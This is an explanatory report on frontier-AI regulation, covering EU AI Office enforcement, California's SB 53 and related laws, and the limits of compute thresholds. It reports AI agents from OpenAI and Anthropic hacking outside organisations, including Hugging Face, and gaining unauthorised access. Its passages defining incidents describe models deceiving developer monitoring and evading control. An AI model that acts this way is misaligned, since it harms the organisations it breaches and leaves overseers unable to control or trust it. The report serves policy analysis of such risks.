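The AI Office has put more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three of them. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

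On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told the providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model, which is its strongest power. Cornelißen observes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The formal steps that have become public are requests for information, and the Commission appears not to have fined anyone or restricted a model under these rules so far.

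The AI Office has little capacity to test models. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026, just over one for each company that received a letter in August. The comparison is rough, because many recipients don't have a model in the systemic-risk tier, and the AI Office can call on its other units and outside experts. But a single frontier developer can assign more people than that to testing its own models, so the AI Office will probably have to rely heavily on what providers tell it.

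Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. They may notice problems early because they use the model every day and are entitled to documentation the public never sees.

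### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act in July 2026, just before enforcement began. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. It gave providers of general-purpose models no such delay, and it did not change the 10^25 threshold, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers over models or the maximum fine.

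The Omnibus made only one direct change to the rules for these models. It removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56 to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code adequately covers the duties and publishes the result. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, which could lead to legal disputes.

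The larger changes concern AI systems, the finished products that run on models. The AI Office alone now supervises a system if the system's developer, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a bank's customer-service tool built on an OpenAI model would normally remain under national supervision. There are exceptions, including for critical infrastructure and the courts.

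The AI Office also gained stronger powers to investigate the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily turnover. The articles on models contain no comparable power to search offices. However, an investigation of a chatbot might turn up evidence about the model behind it, and the amended Act allows the AI Office to use what it collects for the purposes of the whole regulation, including the duties on models.

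## Which models and companies does California's frontier law cover, and what does it demand?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish basic facts about each model they release and report serious incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It doesn't set a safety level that models must reach or require outside audits. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

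### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. His first, SB 1047, covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, left the cost estimate to the developer's reasonable judgement.

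SB 1047's cost test would have exempted some models above the compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, model C from the earlier table would have cost about $71 million to train, so the bill would not have covered it. At that price, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and that number would have risen as computing became cheaper. SB 53 has no cost test, so it covers model C.

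Before training a model, a developer under SB 1047 had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy the developer controlled. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

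From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and cloud companies would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. Every newly trained model under the bill cost at least $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million.

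Supporters considered these demands modest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a slightly earlier version of the bill in *SB 1047* (2024). It argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what the companies already claimed to do, and called the bill "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry.

Newsom (2024) disagreed about the method in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing even the most basic tasks, without considering whether it worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait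 for a catastrophe, and he was open to a California-only law if it was based on evidence.

### How legislators narrowed SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Their June 2025 report discussed transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based SB 53 on parts of it.

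Legislators then cut the bill back in its last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from 11 September, lists the changes and says they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | $100 million | $500 million |
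| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Power to adjust who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on official advice |

Legislators also dropped a provision on shutting models down. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. An intermediate version of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they could, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law doesn't mention shutdown. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (San Francisco Public Press), attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

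The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the revenue threshold, arguing that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small company that had built a highly capable model. These groups have an interest in spreading the burden beyond their largest members, but the governor's working group had made the same point with the same example. The Legislature kept the threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and wrote into the law that their models might need further legislation later.

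Newsom's criticism of SB 1047 also applies to the scope of SB 53. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and misses the same small, specialised models. The main difference is that it requires much less of developers above the threshold.

### Which models and developers are covered

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) starts from the "foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model. Such a model learns from a broad data set, has general outputs by design and can adapt to many distinct tasks. The Act then defines three narrower terms:

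- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.
- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, and has used or intends to use that much compute.
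- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Counting integer operations closes a possible loophole, since chips can do some of a model's arithmetic with whole numbers. The definition is otherwise less specific than the EU's. It doesn't specify how to estimate the total, how large an error is acceptable, or whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic training text that it keeps private. The European Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Under California's wording, the developer could argue that generating text isn't part of the training run, so the model falls below the state's threshold.

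A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, so some duties apply before the model exists. For example, it must not silence or punish employees who report dangers. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. If a frontier developer earns $450 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2028. Money from investors is not revenue, so a start-up could raise several billion dollars and train one of the world's most capable models but have only the lighter duties. A small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation has the heavier duties from the start, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates.

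The working group had also warned that a revenue threshold could cover big companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 reduces this risk because a retailer or bank would be covered only if it trained a frontier model itself. Starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to update the three definitions.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

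Most of the law's duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's work includes building, storing, using and deploying the model. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

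- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

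The words "single incident" could exclude harm that builds up from many small events. If copies of a model, acting independently, committed 3,000 unrelated thefts of $500,000 each, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether the thefts could count as one. SB 1047 was broader here, at least for cyberattacks on infrastructure, because it covered damage from a "series" of attacks.

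The incidents that developers must report are a separate category. A critical safety incident is any of these four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

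Theft of a model's weights therefore counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or the theft leads to a catastrophe. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. A thief may wait months before misusing the weights, so a warning at the time of the theft would be more useful than one after an injury.

California's definition might also not have covered the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Nobody appears to have been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack under SB 53 only if the models had deceived its monitoring and the incident had met the fourth category's other conditions.

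### What developers must publish

The law gives every frontier developer a basic set of duties and adds to them for large ones.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | | Publish it and comply with it |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risks from internal use | | Send summaries to the state |
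| Critical safety incidents | Report them | |
| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Anonymous reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks. It must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before deploying the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and takes account of recognised standards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

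A developer must publish the transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under the framework. Developers may put the report in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

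Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Reports to the state

Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they inform the agency in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain the summaries through California's open-records law. Business groups still objected, arguing that quarterly reports were unnecessary and might attract hackers or foreign adversaries.

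Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a model deceiving the company's monitoring system in a dangerous way, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering it. The developer may correct its report later if it learns more.

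Members of the public can report incidents too. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose which public reports to read. It can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

### Whistleblowers

A frontier developer may not use contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

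These rules protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. Outside testers and auditors aren't covered either, although they may be the first to see a model behave dangerously.

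The law makes it easier for the employees it covers to win a case. An employee must show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees and can grant temporary relief while the case continues.

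Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from employees. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and inform directors and senior officers at least every quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. Business groups said that existing law already protected employees who make such reports and that terms like "substantial danger" were too subjective, especially in research, where experts often disagree about what is risky.

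### Penalties and enforcement

A large frontier developer is subject to a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty. The law doesn't specify whether a missing document counts as one violation or as a new one every day.

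SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although a summary from the Office of the Governor of California (2025) describes the penalty as applying to "noncompliance" in general. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law, but SB 53 doesn't let the state fine it. An employee could still sue the company for retaliation, and the Attorney General might find another California statute to use.

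A $1 million penalty is small for the large developers. It is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion, which could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU. Bad publicity may well worry such a company more. But the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the Legislature did not agree.

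The Attorney General appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. That alone doesn't show whether companies are complying, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised report on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

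### Holding companies to their own promises

SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover but lets each company decide what to say about them. Suppose two large developers both find that their new models can plan serious cyberattacks. The first has promised in its framework not to release such a model until outside experts have checked the safeguards. The second has promised only to consider appropriate measures. If both release their models immediately, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't.

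A cautious company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later without any authority's approval, as long as it publishes the change and a justification. The committee's analysis acknowledges that the law sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, and describes the law's approach as "very light-touch".

The argument for this approach is partly about competition. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote to the Legislature that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models would have a growing incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with rivals. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The incentive it described is real, even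 though Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since a law modelled on its existing practice would require few changes from it.

Another argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical standards into a statute. Newsom wrote in his veto message that methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing rapidly. Developers also know far more about their models than legislators do, and the working group compared this to the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Publication at least gives outsiders something to examine, and a developer that breaks a public promise can be penalized.

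The defence is convincing as a case for SB 53 over no law, but weaker as a case for leaving out audits. Anthropic's letter cited the working group's principle of "trust but verify", yet the Legislature had removed the bill's provision for regular verification. The Attorney General can compare a company's conduct with its framework only if evidence of that conduct comes out, most likely from the company's own reports or its employees.

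### The auditing laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about independent checks on AI. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors with officially recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising them and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

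The bill's author first proposed a stronger version, in which private bodies would have certified AI models as safe, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but made it harder for victims to sue. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

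The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

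A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a large frontier developer follows its SB 53 framework seems to qualify. It is less clear whether the definition includes purely technical work, such as testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, described opposition from the Business Software Alliance, an industry group that feared separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to adopt national "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called it the first such AI safety law in the nation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy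 Regulation* (2026), a law firm's overview, instead counts California as the third state with a law on independent AI verification, after Connecticut and Virginia.

The auditing laws may eventually affect SB 53. One objection to compulsory audits is that there are few qualified auditors and no agreed rules for their work. If California builds an auditing profession with recognised standards by 2029, that objection will weaken, and the Legislature could bring back the audit requirement it dropped in 2025.

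### New York and Illinois

New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The version that the state's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. However, it didn't require a transparency report for each model, and it had no procedure for reviewing its definitions. New York's amendments of March 2026 moved the law towards California's wording, so the 2025 comparison is no longer reliable. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's definition of a frontier model, so a developer can use the same threshold of 10^26 operations in all three states.

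## Does training compute pick out the models that matter?

Training compute picks out most of the leading AI models, but it is getting worse at separating them from the rest. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so each fixed threshold covers more models that are far behind the frontier. Developers have also learned to get more ability out of the same compute, so a model below a threshold may now match a model from a few years ago that was above it.

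### How many models are above the thresholds

The most careful public count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that estimates the training compute of AI models. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, from about a dozen developers. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. The list stops at mid-2025 and doesn't include GPT-5, so the number today must be higher. The count had already been rising fast. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found about 20 such models in Epoch's data at the end of 2024, none of them above 10^26.

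By mid-2025, two models on the list had estimates above California's threshold. All five models below are above the EU's.

| Model | Developer | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | low precision | below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | high precision | below |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | low precision | below |
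| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative | above |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision | above |

Epoch AI's notes on Claude Opus 4 give a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations for its training compute, so the model could be on either side of California's 10^26 threshold. In an undated summary, Epoch lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

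Most of these figures are rough. In its main database, Epoch AI considers a "confident" estimate accurate to within a factor of 3, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 30. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, describes these ranges as 90 percent confidence intervals. On the list of 33 models, only nine estimates have the high-precision label. Eight models have no estimate, and Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Another six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, close enough to the EU threshold that the 30 percent error the European Commission allows could put them on either side of it.

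When a developer published too little about a model's training, Epoch often estimated the compute from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold. The method also assumes that compute and ability rise together, so a count that relies on it can't be evidence that they do.

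No comparable count exists for late 2026, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch extrapolated the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year, and assumed that other runs would be spread below the largest much as they had been since 2010. It counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model, because R1 is V3 with further training. A regulator that counted every released version separately would get a higher number.

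### Why a fixed threshold falls behind

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that matches the largest training run today will be a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months. In late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he is about right, the EU threshold is now about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and California's is about a tenth.

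Inflection-2, a 2023 model on Epoch's list, took about 10^25 operations to train and is far behind today's best models, but a model trained today with slightly more compute would still be presumed to belong in the EU's stricter tier. The list also includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Making good videos does not obviously amount to matching "the most advanced models" in the sense of the AI Act, and the providers could argue this to the Commission.

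The thresholds miss models in other fields. Epoch looked for models above 10^25 in biology, audio and game-playing and found none. A specialised biology model could matter a good deal for the risk of biological weapons, but it would be below both thresholds and might not count as general-purpose. The rescinded federal order of 2023 addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither the EU's rules for systemic-risk models nor SB 53 has an equivalent.

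### GPT-5 and its larger predecessor

For years, OpenAI trained each new generation of its GPT models with roughly a hundred times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for pre-training if that pattern had continued. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no figure for GPT-5 but concludes that it probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

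Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, GPT-5 took fewer and is below California's threshold, though probably above the EU's. But that figure doesn't fit well with Epoch's article on GPT-5, which puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would buy nearly 3 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 may therefore be above California's threshold, and GPT-5 could be on either side of it.

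The difference would matter legally for a similar model released today. A company that had already trained a frontier model would still be a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so the company wouldn't have to publish one for a model below the threshold, even if that model was its best.

Other leading models partly fit the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's much larger Llama 4 Behemoth didn't clearly beat the best models from competing companies. Ranking models by training compute would therefore have been a poor guide to which were best in that period, even though nearly all of the best ones were above 10^25.

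### Getting more from the same training

Better algorithms are the oldest reason that training compute is an imperfect measure of ability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch puts the improvement in chips at about 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 4 by 1.49 leaves a factor of roughly 2.7 a year for algorithms, though this is crude because the two figures cover different periods. After three years at that rate, an ability that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the EU threshold.

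Whether lawmakers should raise or lower a fixed compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find the most advanced models, which is how the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities, it becomes too low as the largest training runs grow. But a threshold meant to find every model that can help someone build a weapon becomes too high, because each year a smaller training run is enough to produce such a model. Critics who want to raise the 10^25 figure and critics who think it misses dangerous models can therefore both be right, because they want it to serve different purposes.

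A second change came with "reasoning models", which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch estimates that until recently most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for later training. The new methods, which appeared around September 2024, let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training.

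Both laws count later training, but in this example the total still falls from $202 million to $22 million with every stage included. Epoch expected the effect to be temporary. It cites one estimate that developers could increase this kind of later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training to match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

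### Building on earlier models

Developers rarely build a model without drawing on earlier ones. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two other techniques under "model reuse". Kickstarting uses an existing model as a guide early in training, and reincarnation carries the results of earlier training into a new run. They estimate that reuse can reduce training compute by up to about 90 percent, so a model could match the abilities of one trained from scratch with up to about ten times as much compute.

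The Commission's guidelines leave a parent model's training out of the new model's total, and Epoch raised the same issue about GPT-5 without settling it. Counting all of that training would also give strange results. A tiny model that learned a narrow skill from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would exceed both thresholds, although it might be able to do very little.

Another technique, model expansion, enlarges an existing model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 percent less compute than training a model of the same quality from scratch. An expanded model that took 5 × 10^24 operations in total could therefore match a model trained from scratch with anywhere from 6.25 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, to 2.1 × 10^25, which is about twice the threshold.

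### More compute for each task

The most discussed objection is that neither threshold counts inference compute. A model can use more of it on a task by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by attempting a problem many times and choosing the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on rules for inference, found no regime that imposes duties based on inference compute.

Ord argues that inference can stand in for training to a considerable extent. He draws on studies which found that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as between 3 and 10 times as much pre-training. Expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, one step up in inference is worth between half a step and a full step in pre-training. Ord takes 0.7 as a rule of thumb:

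effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Ord's main example is a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. If it uses 10,000 (10^4) times as much inference compute as usual, the formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That is about 6 × 10^26 operations, which he rounds to 10^27. On that task, the model would perform like one trained with compute well above California's threshold.

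The result depends heavily on the exchange rate. At 0.5, the low end of the range, the same model would only reach the level of 10^26, and at the high end it would reach 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Their estimates are weaker confirmation of Ord's range than they seem, because one of the studies behind that range is also by Villalobos.

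The most important of several limits Ord names is that many techniques for using extra inference compute reach a plateau, beyond which more compute brings no improvement. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might not be able to make good use of most of it, and getting past a plateau takes substantial research. But Ord thought in 2025 that developers were pushing the plateaus back very quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, then the company's smallest reasoning model.

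Extra inference compute helps most with problems that take people a long time and those where a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. It helps less with work that relies on intuition or recall. It also adds to the cost of every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent, using 10,000 times the compute raises the cost to $100, which is affordable for a few important problems but not for a chatbot with millions of users. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because planning one serious cyberattack might be worth the money.

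Ord thinks that adding inference to the legal total would create a new problem. The current thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that can't be. A threshold that included inference would depend on how someone uses a model, so the same weights could be above it at one time and below it at another. He suggests that the law could instead cover models with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training, plus models above a lower figure such as 10^24 if later training has taught them to benefit from large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Reasoning models are now so common that the second part would probably cover a great many models.

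Developers can also use inference during training, and the existing count works better for this use. Ord describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go. The program began with a model that could judge positions without searching ahead. During practice games, it combined this model with a search through thousands of possible moves, which made it much stronger but much slower. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves this combination chose, and repeated the process with the improved model. If a language model's developer did something similar, the operations used to produce training examples would contribute to the finished model's abilities. The developer would generally count those operations under the Commission's guidelines. California's wording is less clear about whether they count.

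### Replies to the objections

Heim and Koessler proposed using a threshold only as a first filter, with the real assessment coming afterwards. On that view, it is acceptable for some harmless models to exceed the threshold. This defence weakens somewhat as the number of models grows, since a filter that passes hundreds of them on for assessment no longer saves much testing. But the burden also depends on the number of companies, and Epoch's 33 models came from only about a dozen developers, most of which can reuse their procedures from one model to the next.

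The EU can also excuse a weak model above the threshold or designate a capable one below it. Because the criteria for designation include measured ability, the Commission could take account of what a model gains from distillation or long reasoning. But designation works one model at a time, and the Commission must first notice the model and gather enough evidence.

California's law has neither correction. No state authority can extend it to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is, and a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 can't get an exemption by showing that the model is harmless. Errors in the threshold therefore matter more in California, although the duties are lighter.

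Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds and improve the count. They propose adjusting a model's total for the techniques its developer used:

| Technique | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | Consider a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | Factor in a saving of 20 to 76 percent |
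| Extra inference compute | Consider the training compute it can replace |

The proposal on fine-tuning concerned the 2023 federal order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15 percent because fine-tuning appeared to raise performance by about 2 percent, a statistically significant amount, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. The EU and California now go further by counting fine-tuning from the first operation.

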